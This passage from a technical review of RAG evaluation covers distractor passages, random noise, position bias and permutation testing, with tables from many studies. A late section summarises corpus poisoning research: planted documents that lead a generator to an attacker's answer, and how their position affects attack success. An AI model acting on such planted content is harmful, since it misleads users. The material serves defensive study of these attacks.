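| Falcon 3 7B | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.00 | 1.00 |

For Qwen 2.5 7B, the scores predicted how the model would answer when the prompt also contained the gold passage. The model answered correctly when the other passage was the patents one, but answered 1987 when it was the Porsche one.

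Amiraz and colleagues found that different models' scores correlate strongly, and argue that the distracting effect depends mainly on the passage. But the exceptions can be large. In the airbag example, the patents passage distracted Llama 3.2 3B more than the Porsche passage did. Testers should therefore calculate the scores with their own generator.

The measure also leaves out several things:

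- It records whether the model is willing to answer, not whether the answer is wrong. A model that ignores the instruction and answers correctly from memory also gets a high score. For this reason, the study uses the scores only to compare passages for the same question.
- It works only for passages already known to be irrelevant. A gold passage should also make the model answer, so a high score cannot identify distractors in live search results.
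- It assumes that the model can follow the instruction to abstain. Falcon 3 3B often did not, which explains its very high scores for most passages.
- It tests one passage at a time, so it misses cases where several passages support the same wrong answer.

### What a distractor does beside the gold passage

Amiraz and colleagues used 4,700 questions from four public sets: Natural Questions, PopQA, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. To test whether DE predicts real errors, they added one irrelevant passage to prompts containing a question from Natural Questions and its gold passage. They called the passage a hard distractor if its DE was above 0.8 and a weak one if it was below 0.2. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over both orders of the two passages.

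| Model | Gold only | Gold and weak distractor | Gold and hard distractor | Loss from the hard distractor, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 5.9 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 | 11.5 |
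| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 8.7 |

Adding a single hard distractor lowered every model's score by at least 5.9 points, even though the correct answer was in the prompt. The 70B model's score fell the least, but not much less than the 8B model's.

In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect for true passages. They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions, each with two misleading passages that support the same wrong answer. One states a true fact about the wrong year, place or entity, and the other makes a false claim about the right one. They tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, counting only questions that a model could answer without any passage. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong answer.

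| Misleading passage | Alone | With the gold passage |
|---|---|---|
| True, but about something else | 29.3% | 0.9% |
| False | 75.4% | 21.0% |

One model, OLMo 2 13B, switched 72.8% of the time when it saw only the true passage. The other five averaged 20.6%.

The tests differ in difficulty, which may explain why the 0.9% seems to conflict with the losses of 6 to 11 points in the earlier study. In MisleadQA, every passage is a single claim that names its year, place or entity, and the models could already answer the questions correctly. Amiraz and colleagues used longer passages and open-ended answers, and chose the passages most likely to mislead, including some that a model had written to suggest a wrong answer. Their questions could also be ambiguous, such as one about "the first airbag".

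Many real collections are probably closer to the harder test. If chunking separates the heading "Phones" from the sentence "Return within 14 days", a model can't tell from the passage what the rule applies to. Even when the wording was explicit, the models in MisleadQA often missed the mismatch. When asked separately whether the true passage applied to the question, they correctly said no in only 62.4% of cases. Even in those cases, they chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time when that passage alone was in the prompt.

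### Why better retrieval brings harder distractors

Amiraz and colleagues found that, with every retrieval method they tested, irrelevant passages near the top of the results distract more than those further down. Adding a reranker raised the average distracting effect of the irrelevant passages in roughly the top five positions.

Their explanation is that the features that mislead a retriever into ranking an irrelevant passage at the top can also mislead a generator. A reranker is harder to mislead, so the irrelevant passages it ranks highly look even more like answers. In the shop example, a reranker would probably keep the passage about returning phones near the top.

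The averages cover only irrelevant passages, and a reranker also moves gold passages up, so they don't show that rerankers make answers worse. But a minimum relevance score would have limited benefit, because it would mostly remove the passages that distract least.

### Finding hard test cases

A tester can collect distractors by taking the top results and removing those that contain the answer. This fails for questions whose top results all contain it. For these, Amiraz and colleagues use answer-skewed retrieval, which subtracts the answer's embedding from the question's:

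$$E^{\text{sub}}(q,a)=E_Q(q)-\lambda E_D(a)$$

Here a is the correct answer, E_Q and E_D are the embedding functions for questions and documents, and λ controls how strongly the search avoids the answer. Suppose the answer "30 days" has the embedding (0, 1). With λ = 1, the laptop question moves from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.8, −0.4). Its dot product with the returns passage at (0.6, 0.8) falls from 0.96 to 0.16. Its dot product with the repair passage at (1, 0) stays at 0.80, so the search now ranks this distractor first.

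The study used λ = 1 because λ = 0.5 returned almost the same documents as an ordinary search, while λ = 2 returned mostly weak distractors or documents unrelated to the question.

They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of distractor: passages on a related topic, hypothetical situations, denials of a wrong answer ("it is a common misconception that…") and hedged wrong answers. The hedged answers distracted most on average, and the related-topic passages least. The Lincoln example is a related-topic passage, so a test using only passages like it would be too easy.

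Ordinary search with a reranker produced the most distracting passage more often than any other method, but for about 48% of questions another method found or wrote a more distracting one. Combining methods therefore gives a harder test. Written distractors may not resemble anything in the pipeline's collection, so testers should report results for retrieved and written distractors separately.

### Can random passages help?

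*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) reported that distractors reduce accuracy but random passages can increase it. The second claim would give developers a reason to add irrelevant text to prompts. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the result and changed the experimental settings to find its cause.

This table gives their accuracy in per cent for Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions, under the original settings and with the gold passage next to the question.

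| Passages added to the gold passage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors | 56.5 | 42.8 | 39.6 | 38.9 | 37.1 | 41.4 |
| Random passages | 56.5 | 48.8 | 50.3 | 56.6 | 55.9 | 58.7 |

Even here, adding one random passage lowered accuracy by almost 8 points, and adding 14 raised it by only about 2. The gain was larger when random passages were added to ordinary search results. Adding 15 random passages to four from the retriever Contriever raised accuracy from 18.7% to 26.1%.

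Under the original prompt, the models had to answer in at most five tokens, or with "NO-RES" if no document contained an answer, and the software cut off the output after 15 tokens. It also sent the prompt as plain text instead of in the chat format the models were trained on. Mazuryk and colleagues changed these settings one after another.

| Settings | Llama 2, no random passages | Llama 2, 14 random passages | Llama 3, no random passages | Llama 3, 14 random passages |
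|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt and limit | 60.9 | 61.0 | 14.6 | 67.9 |
| With chat format | 9.1 | 22.9 | 67.5 | 35.2 |
| With 100 output tokens as well | 54.7 | 68.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| With a simpler instruction as well | 81.3 | 78.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |

In the first row, Llama 3 8B's apparent 53-point gain from random passages is measured against a baseline without them, where it mostly copied placeholder text from the instruction instead of answering. In the second row, the models often began with an introduction and reached the 15-token limit before giving the answer. In the third, about half of Llama 2's wrong answers without random passages contained "NO-RES", although the gold passage was in the prompt.

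The random passages seem to have reduced these output faults rather than helped the models understand the evidence. The simpler instruction, which dropped both the five-token limit and "NO-RES", removed the benefit. Under the final settings, adding 14 random passages lowered the scores of the five models tested by between 0.2 and 2.6 points. The original effect persisted at higher precision, so quantisation, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision, did not explain it either.

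The reproduction does not settle every case. With a different instruction that let the models say they were unsure, Qwen 2.5 7B gained 2.2 points from random passages. Mazuryk and colleagues always included the gold passage in their tests with the new settings, and did not repeat the test on ordinary search results, where the original gains were larger.

Two other studies used different kinds of noise and reached different conclusions. *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (2024) sorted documents by similarity to the question and added five from one band at a time to the gold documents. Documents from every band made the answers less correct. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) reports average gains of 3.3% for Llama 3 8B and 1.7% for Qwen2 7B from "illegal sentences", which are ungrammatical strings of words that resemble retrieved passages even less than random encyclopedia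 text does.

The reported benefit of noise therefore depends on the added text, the prompt format, the output limit, the rule for refusals and the position of the gold passage. None of these results gives developers a good reason to add random text to a current pipeline. A tester who sees a gain from it should first check the raw outputs for refusals and cut-off answers.

### Reasoning models and misleading context

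*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that reason at length before answering, which might help them notice that a passage does not apply. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, has 11 datasets covering RAG, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Each question appears alone or with a random document, an irrelevant chat history or a hard negative, here a misleading text that a language model wrote for that question.

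The study's headline figure, a fall of up to 80%, comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which already had the lowest average of the seven models without distractors. With hard negatives, its average fell from 32.4 to 6.3. The average for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model without distractors, fell by 38.3%.

Lee and colleagues' use of the harmonic mean also makes the drop look larger. This mean divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, so one score near zero can pull it down sharply. The 8B model's score on a retail customer service test fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and that low score largely determines its final average. With an ordinary mean of the same 11 scores, the model's average falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's falls by 29%.

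For a RAG pipeline, the three RAG datasets are more informative. This table gives ordinary means of their scores.

| Model | No distractor | Random document | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0 | 77.0 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.5 | 68.3 | 45.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.1 | 67.1 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70.1 | 53.7 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 66.2 | 58.4 | 25.6 |

Hard negatives lowered scores more than random documents did for every model here except DeepSeek-R1. Random documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 2 points, close to the small losses in the reproduction by Mazuryk and colleagues.

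Lee and colleagues found that when distractors were present, accuracy fell as models used more reasoning tokens. Giving the models tools and a multi-step workflow improved scores on clean questions, but on noisy ones they scored lower than models without them. The models date from 2025 and the hard negatives are synthetic, so the results may not hold for newer models reading retrieved text.

### Whole documents and the effect of length

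Adding distractors also makes a prompt longer, and length alone might reduce accuracy. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *MUDDLE*. They asked 270 questions about long documents and added two or four other whole documents, either on the same topic or chosen without regard to topic. Both kinds had 10 to 40 pages. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Source alone | 2 on-topic | 2 random | 4 on-topic | 4 random |
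|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

On-topic documents lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 3 to 4 points more than random ones did, a significant difference with both sizes pooled (p = 0.016). With four on-topic documents, gpt-5-mini and grok-4.3 scored about 6 points lower than with the source alone, while gemini-3.5-flash's score barely changed.

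These losses are much smaller than those in NoisyBench. The added documents were real ones that happened to share a topic, not texts written to mislead on a particular question. Each result comes from a single run, and the on-topic prompts were somewhat longer. With two added documents, the median length was 278,000 characters against 251,000. Luo and colleagues therefore describe the effect as directional, not precise.

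The effect of adding more distractors is also uncertain. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) proposes this formula for accuracy with N distractors:

$$A(N)\approx a_0+(1-a_0)\,q^{N}$$

Here a₀ is the accuracy from guessing, and q can be read as the chance that the correct passage stays ahead of one distractor. If a₀ = 0.1 and q = 0.95, accuracy is 80% with five distractors and 42% with twenty. GPT-4o's accuracy on a synthetic lookup task did fall as distractors increased. But in the reproduction with Llama 2, the first distractor caused most of the loss and the next 13 made little difference, which does not fit the formula. Testers should measure accuracy with several different numbers of distractors instead of extrapolating from one.

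### Distractors in the 1,000-question example

In the baseline example, which uses invented numbers, the gold passage reaches the prompt for 800 of 1,000 questions, and the pipeline answers 730 correctly. A tester can isolate the effect of distractors by leaving every retrieved gold passage in place and replacing only the other passages. A control run with random passages of the same length shows how much of any loss in accuracy comes from length.

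| Other passages in the prompt | Correct, gold passage in prompt | Correct, gold passage missing | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| As retrieved | 680 of 800 (85%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 730 |
| Random, same length | 696 of 800 (87%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 746 |
| Hard distractors | 616 of 800 (77%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 656 |

Recall is 80% in all three runs, so a retrieval test would not detect a problem. But the run with hard distractors produces 74 fewer correct answers than the run with the passages as retrieved. Of these, 64 are lost through the fall in a_hit, the accuracy with the gold passage in the prompt, and 10 through the fall in a_miss, the accuracy without it. The 90-answer gap between the random and hard runs is due to the passages' content, since their length is the same.

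### Remedies

#### Fewer passages

Retrieving fewer passages removes some distractors but may also remove the gold passage. Suppose the tester cuts the number of passages in the hard-distractor run, and the gold passage reaches only 740 prompts. If a_miss stays at 20%, the pipeline answers 52 of the other 260 questions correctly. To match the previous total of 656, it needs 604 correct answers from the 740, so a_hit must rise from 77% to about 82%.

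*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) shows how much accuracy on shortened prompts depends on which text is removed. Arjmandi cut prompts to a quarter of their length, either by deleting the middle or by deleting only text that the task did not need. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 240 questions from BABILong, a synthetic test that hides short facts in long stretches of unrelated prose. He ran the full prompts twice.

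| Model | Full prompt, two runs | Middle deleted | Only unneeded text deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6, 19.6 | 5.8 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3, 32.5 | 15.8 | 42.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.7, 72.5 | 28.3 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1, 93.3 | 30.8 | 95.0 |

Deleting the middle left all the facts intact in fewer than 1% of prompts, so the large losses come from missing evidence. When the facts stayed, shorter prompts significantly helped the two weaker models and made little difference to the others. In a real pipeline, no one knows in advance which text a question requires, so these gains are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The deleted text was mostly unrelated to the questions, though, and removing true distractors might help more.

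#### Training on hard distractors

Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on 800 questions, each with five passages. Half of the prompts contained one relevant passage and four highly distracting ones, and the other half contained only distractors. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on ordinary search results, with and without a reranker.

The largest improvement over ordinary training was about 7.5 percentage points, for the 3B model on WebQuestions. The 8B model gained between 2 and 3 points on three of the four question sets and did slightly worse on PopQA. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of models trained on unreranked search results and on hard distractors, with separate figures for prompts with and without a relevant passage.

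| Model and test | Relevant passage present: ordinary training | Relevant passage present: hard training | No relevant passage: ordinary training | No relevant passage: hard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, WebQuestions | 55.1 | 58.7 | 20.7 | 35.0 |
| 8B, Natural Questions | 62.4 | 59.8 | 21.0 | 32.0 |

Most of the gain came from prompts that did not contain the answer. The training evidently taught the models to ignore the passages and answer from memory, which helps with public facts they already know. An assistant for a private collection has no such memory. The training also rewarded answering even when no passage supported an answer, so it could make such an assistant more likely to invent one. Developers should test a model trained this way on questions whose answers are not in their collection.

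Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers and for using helpful information in its reasoning. This raised its scores with hard negatives by 3 to 4 points on each of the three RAG datasets, but they remained well below those with random documents.

#### Abstention

A pipeline can also instruct the generator to abstain when no passage answers the question. In MisleadQA, Wang and colleagues told the models to use only applicable passages and to abstain if there were none or if they conflicted. When the prompt contained only a true but inapplicable passage, the kind of wrong answer it was meant to elicit fell from 29.3% to 15.1% of responses. Abstentions rose from 12.2% to 77.9%, and correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%.

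Most of those lost answers came from memory, so an organisation that wants every answer to rest on its own documents may accept the loss. But the instruction also lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% when the prompt contained only the gold passage, even though a model following it should have given the correct answer. In the noise experiments, models scored 3 to 11 points lower with the instruction that let them say they were unsure than with the one that didn't, even when the prompt contained only the gold passage. The two instructions also differed in other wording, so the option to abstain may not explain the whole gap.

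A test of abstention should therefore count correct answers, misled answers and abstentions separately, with and without the gold passage. At the laptop shop, a refusal sends the customer to a member of staff, while the answer "14 days" may lead her to keep a laptop that she could have returned.

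## Whether the order of passages changes the answer

Amiraz and colleagues put a distractor beside a gold passage and averaged accuracy over both orders, so the average doesn't show whether order made a difference. If its generator has a position bias, the laptop shop's assistant might answer correctly when the returns passage comes first in the prompt and wrongly when it comes third.

### The "lost in the middle" curve

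Liu, Lin and colleagues made the problem widely known in *Lost in the Middle* (2023). They gave language models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position in the prompt. Accuracy was highest when the document came first or last and lowest when it came in the middle, so a graph of accuracy against position is U-shaped. Researchers call the advantage of early text "primacy bias" and that of late text "recency bias".

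The curve comes from tests of 2023 models on fairly short prompts, and later studies did not always find it. The experiment also used exactly one useful document among irrelevant ones, a mix that a real search seldom returns.

### Why the first and last passages might have an advantage

The U could come from two features of attention, the step in which a language model updates its representation of each token with information from other tokens.

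The first feature is causal masking, which lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The first passage can therefore influence how the model represents every later passage, while the last passage influences only the text after it. This advantage grows as information passes through the model's layers.

The second is position encoding, which gives the model information about each token's position. Some methods also weaken attention between distant tokens. ALiBi, for example, subtracts a penalty that grows with distance. The model writes its answer at the end of the prompt, so weakening distant attention favours late passages.

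A toy calculation shows how the two can combine. Treat three equally relevant passages as three single units, and ask how much each contributes to the representation at the end. If every unit attends equally to everything it can see, the shares after two layers are

$$\tfrac13(1,0,0)+\tfrac13\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0\right)+\tfrac13\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13\right)=\left(\tfrac{11}{18},\tfrac{5}{18},\tfrac{2}{18}\right)$$

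The second row of the table instead halves the attention with each step back, and the third row averages the two.

| Rule | First passage | Middle passage | Last passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal attention, two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Attention halves with each step back, one layer | 14% | 29% | 57% |
| Average | 38% | 28% | 34% |

The average forms a U, but this shows only that the explanation is possible. Real attention depends on content, and the balance between the two effects can vary by model.

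Evidence also suggests that causal masking and position encoding do not fully explain position bias. *Attention Basin* (Yi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much attention each retrieved document received from the question's tokens in ten models, and found that the first and last documents received the most. The pattern disappeared when the researchers removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]", so that the documents ran together. Both mechanisms still applied to the altered text, so the models must also respond to the boundaries between documents. Removing these markers also made the text harder to read, which could have disturbed attention in other ways.

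Yi and colleagues then tested how attention relates to accuracy by giving models two gold documents and one irrelevant document in all six possible orders. Models answered more accurately in the orders where they attended most to the gold documents, and in some cases more accurately than with the gold documents alone.

### How prompt length and training change the curve

Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, argue that prompt length explains much of the disagreement between studies. The U-shaped pattern appeared in tests with prompts of up to about 6,000 tokens, but not in one with prompts of about 100,000. The researchers therefore measured length as a share of the context window, the longest input a model accepts.

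They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. In each test, they placed the relevant text at the beginning, middle or end and added irrelevant text until the prompt filled between 6% and 100% of the window. With F, M and L for the accuracy at the three positions, their measures are

$$\text{primacy}=F-M\qquad\text{recency}=L-M$$

Primacy and recency were both positive in prompts that filled up to half the context window, which produced a U-shaped curve. In longer prompts, recency stayed fairly stable, but primacy shrank until early text did no better than text in the middle, and sometimes worse. The curve then mainly rose towards the end of the prompt.

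The researchers also paired each reasoning question with a simpler one that asked only for a fact in the text. When a model could find the fact, the position of the text made little difference to its reasoning. Position bias therefore seems mainly to affect whether a model finds the evidence.

Five passages of 300 tokens fill about 1% of a 128,000-token window, so a typical RAG prompt is well below the shortest length tested for such a model. If the trend holds at shorter lengths, these prompts fall in the U-shaped range. An agent that keeps every search result in its context could move into the other range during a single task.

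Training can also reduce the effect of position. In *LongCrafter*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 synthetic examples whose answers quote the evidence for each step. They then tested the models on sets of 20 documents, with the gold document at position 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20. The trained models found the evidence almost every time at all five positions. Copies trained on other long-context datasets did worse as the gold document moved later, and the accuracy of one fell to about 40%.

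This is good evidence that position bias is not a fixed property of these models. But the test measured whether the models located the evidence, which is easier than answering a question from conflicting passages. It also covered only small models, and the largest model in the tests by Veseli and colleagues had about 70 billion parameters. Neither study establishes how a 2026 frontier model behaves, so teams that use one should measure its position bias themselves.

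### What happens with real search results

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, compared a controlled test with an ordinary search. They used questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, 27.5 million Wikipedia passages and four open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

In the controlled test, the researchers moved one gold passage among weak distractors, which are irrelevant passages that rarely lead the model to answer, then repeated the test with one hard distractor in a fixed slot. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B, the model with the strongest position bias. Slot 5 is nearest the question.

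| Hard distractor | Gold in slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| In slot 3 | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| In slot 5 | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

Without a hard distractor, the best and worst slots differed by less than 4 points. Adding a hard distractor did more harm than any change of slot, and it did the most harm in slot 5, where the gold passage helped most. The distractor's measured effect on whether the model answered was again U-shaped across slots, at 36–44% at the ends and 28–34% in the middle.

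The realistic test used the top five or ten search results, arranged in five ways. The default order puts the top-ranked passage first, and the reversed order puts it last, next to the question. "Best slots" gives the top-ranked passages the slots where gold passages had helped most in the controlled test. "Low distraction" gives them the slots where hard distractors had done least harm. The fifth arrangement is random. This table gives accuracy in per cent with five passages from BGE, a dense retriever, and a reranker.

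| Model | Default | Reversed | Random | Best slots | Low distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

With five passages, no arrangement differed significantly from random order. With ten, the best slots gave Qwen a significant advantage in one case, when the pipeline used BGE without a reranker (71.0% against 68.9%). Cuconasu and colleagues treat this as an isolated exception, which is reasonable given how many comparisons they made.

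#### Two reasons for the small effect

Cuconasu and colleagues attribute the result to hard distractors, which tend to rank near the top along with the gold passages. More than 60% of their questions had at least one hard distractor in the dense retriever's top ten results. Putting the top-ranked passages in the best positions therefore promotes distractors as well as gold passages, and the harm from the distractors offsets the benefit from the gold passages.

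The controlled test supports this explanation but does not prove it. A more direct test would be to remove the hard distractors from real search results and see whether reordering then helps.

A second possible cause, which would apply even without distractors, is that the retriever already puts most gold passages in the same slot. In this invented example, accuracy varies by 10 points between slots.

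| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the gold passage in this slot | 88% | 82% | 78% | 82% | 86% |
| How often the gold passage falls there | 55% | 18% | 12% | 8% | 7% |

The average accuracy is

$$0.55\times88+0.18\times82+0.12\times78+0.08\times82+0.07\times86=85.1$$

Random order puts the gold passage in each slot equally often and scores 83.2%. The best arrangement puts the second-ranked passage in slot 5 and the fifth-ranked in slot 3, and scores only 85.7%. Even with a 10-point bias, a perfect reordering can therefore gain only 0.6 points, a difference that a test on 1,000 questions would probably miss. The worst arrangement, with the top-ranked passage in the middle, scores 80.5%, so the possible loss from reordering is much larger than the possible gain.

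Many questions also retrieve more than one gold passage, so if one lands in a poor position, another may well land in a good one.

#### Limits of the finding

In the study, reversed order scored higher than the default order in 12 of 14 comparisons, by about 1 point on average, across the two values of k and all the combinations of model and retriever. The comparisons share the same questions, so they are not 14 independent results, and the study tested significance only against random order. A similar gain can be estimated from the slot accuracies. If Qwen's gold passages fell in the five slots as often as in the invented example, reversing them would raise accuracy from 80.3% to 81.4%, because this model does best with evidence next to the question.

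Tests on public questions may also understate position bias. Llama 3.3 70B answered 92.2% of the TriviaQA questions without any passages, so the position of a passage could hardly matter there. The three smaller models showed stronger position effects on PopQA, which asks about less familiar subjects. An assistant for a private collection depends almost completely on its passages, so position may affect its answers more than these averages suggest.

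### Whether an attacker gains from position

An attacker who makes a planted document rank high also tends to get it placed first in a default prompt, or last in one that reverses the ranking. Both positions usually favour the attacker, who does not choose the position directly.

In *GRADA*, a paper on a defence that reranks retrieved passages, Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025) measured how a planted document's position affects the attack's success. They used PoisonedRAG's method with one planted document per question and removed the copy of the question that helps it rank. The document led to the attacker's answer for an average of 59% of questions across three datasets when it was in its usual position, and about 50% when it was in the middle of the passages. The fall was largest on MS MARCO. Zheng and colleagues do not name the generator for this comparison, although the success rates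 of the unmodified attack are close to those they report for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

In another experiment, the defence could reorder the passages but not remove any. Reordering alone reportedly lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 17%.

Based on these numbers, position appears to help an attacker moderately. If the ASR were 59% in the first and last of five slots and 50% in the other three, random order would give 53.6%. Shuffling would therefore lower the ASR by about 5 points for a planted passage that would otherwise be first or last, but in the invented example above it also lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.9 points. Shuffling would not affect an attacker who fills all five slots.

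In *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) normally placed their planted document next to the question. They repeated their tests with the document first and in random positions, and describe the results as in line with the main ones. The main results compare a defence with ordinary attention, so the defence kept its advantage, but the attack may still have been stronger in some positions than in others.

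They also found that ordinary causal attention lets a planted document disturb how the model represents the genuine ones, though causal masking limits this to documents that come after it. A planted document in the first slot can therefore affect all the others, while one in the last slot can affect none of them but is closest to the question.

Planted passages can lower accuracy by displacing genuine ones, even if the generator ignores what the planted passages claim. Suppose an attacker in the invented five-slot example plants two passages that always outrank the genuine ones. Gold passages in the first three slots move down two places, and those in the last two slots, which account for 15% of cases, drop out. If accuracy without the gold passage is 25%, average accuracy falls from 85.1% to 71.7%. About two-thirds of this loss comes from the gold passages that drop out, and one-third from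 those that move to worse slots.

### Position inside a long passage

Order can matter before the generator receives any text, because an embedding model may represent some parts of a text better than others. Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, tested this by joining three to six Wikipedia articles into one document of up to 8,192 tokens. They embedded the document with the articles in every possible order and, for each order, calculated the cosine similarity between the whole document's embedding and the embedding of each article alone. Every article appears in every position, so differences between articles cancel out.

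Both models in the study, mGTE and jina-v3, represented the first article noticeably better than the rest, and usually represented the second and third worst. The effect was smaller in English and Chinese than in German, Italian, Korean or Hindi. In documents that mixed languages, English articles remained well represented even in late positions. In mGTE, the token whose representation serves as the document's embedding attended most to the opening text, which partly explains the bias.

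The shop's vectors show how this could change a search. Suppose the shop stores its returns policy, embedded at (0.6, 0.8), and its public holiday notice, embedded at (−0.6, 0.8), as one long passage. The model weights the first part 0.7 and the second 0.3. The table compares the result with the customer's question at (0.8, 0.6).

| First part | Embedding of the long passage | Cosine with the question |
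|---|---|---|
| Returns policy | (0.24, 0.80) | 0.80 |
| Holiday notice | (−0.24, 0.80) | 0.34 |

The long passage scores about the same as the repairs passage (0.80) when the returns policy comes first, but far lower when the holiday notice does, even though the long passage contains the same words in both cases.

This bias lowers r, the share of prompts that contain the gold passage, and rearranging the prompt cannot fix this. Schuhmacher and colleagues propose a correction that spreads the model's attention evenly over the document during embedding. Shorter passages are a simpler remedy because each covers one subject. However, the study used articles of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and did not test short passages. A tester can check for the bias by moving the answer sentence from the end of a passage to the beginning, embedding both versions, and comparing their ranks for the same question.

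### A permutation test for a live pipeline

A tester can measure the effect of order from saved prompts, without changing what users see. The retrieved passages stay the same, and only their order changes:

1. Save the question and the retrieved passages for each test question.
2. Generate an answer with the passages in the pipeline's normal order.
3. Generate m more answers, each with the passages in a new random order.
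4. Score all the answers in the same way.
5. Generate a second answer in the normal order, to find out how many results change by chance.

Let c_i0 be 1 if the answer to question i is correct in the normal order and 0 if not, and let c_i1 to c_im be the results in the random orders. The test statistic is the average advantage of the normal order over n questions:

$$T=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(c_{i0}-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}c_{ij}\right)$$

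If order makes no difference, any of the m + 1 answers to a question could equally well have been the one in the normal order. The tester therefore picks one of them at random for each question, treats it as the normal one, and recalculates T. After B repetitions, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:|T_b|\ge|T|\}}{B+1}$$

For example, the pipeline might answer 730 of 1,000 questions correctly with the passages in their normal order and an average of 716 across four random orders. T is then 1.4 points. If 213 of 10,000 relabellings give a value at least as large, p is 0.021, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Cuconasu and colleagues compared their arrangements with random order using a Wilcoxon test, another method for paired results.

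Average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. Suppose reversing the passages turns 38 correct answers wrong and 46 wrong answers right. The net gain of 8 is well within chance, but 84 answers have changed. If two runs in the same order differ on 30 questions, order probably accounts for more than half of the 84 changes. This matters if small updates to the collection often reorder the retrieved passages.

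The tester can find weak slots by taking the questions with one gold passage in the prompt and rotating the passages so that the gold passage occupies each slot once. With 800 such questions and five slots, this takes 4,000 answers. At an accuracy of 83%, the margin of error for each slot is about ±2.6 points, so the test can detect a gap of 10 points but not one of 2. The cost rises steeply with prompt length. Veseli and colleagues estimate a cost of about $10,000 for their full set of experiments on GPT-4 Turbo, including prompts that fill the context window.

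### Reordering and attention sorting

The simplest remedy is to order the documents by a fixed rule. Yi and colleagues compared four such rules with their own method, AttnRank, on ten models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. AttnRank measures once, on about 400 samples, how much attention a model gives each position, then puts the highest-ranked documents in the positions that get the most. Both test datasets contain questions that need facts from several documents. The table shows average accuracy in per cent with five documents.

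| Order | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.57 | 32.75 |
| Most similar first | 42.63 | 32.85 |
| Most similar last | 43.55 | 34.50 |
| Most similar at both ends | 42.85 | 32.10 |
| AttnRank | 44.72 | 34.72 |

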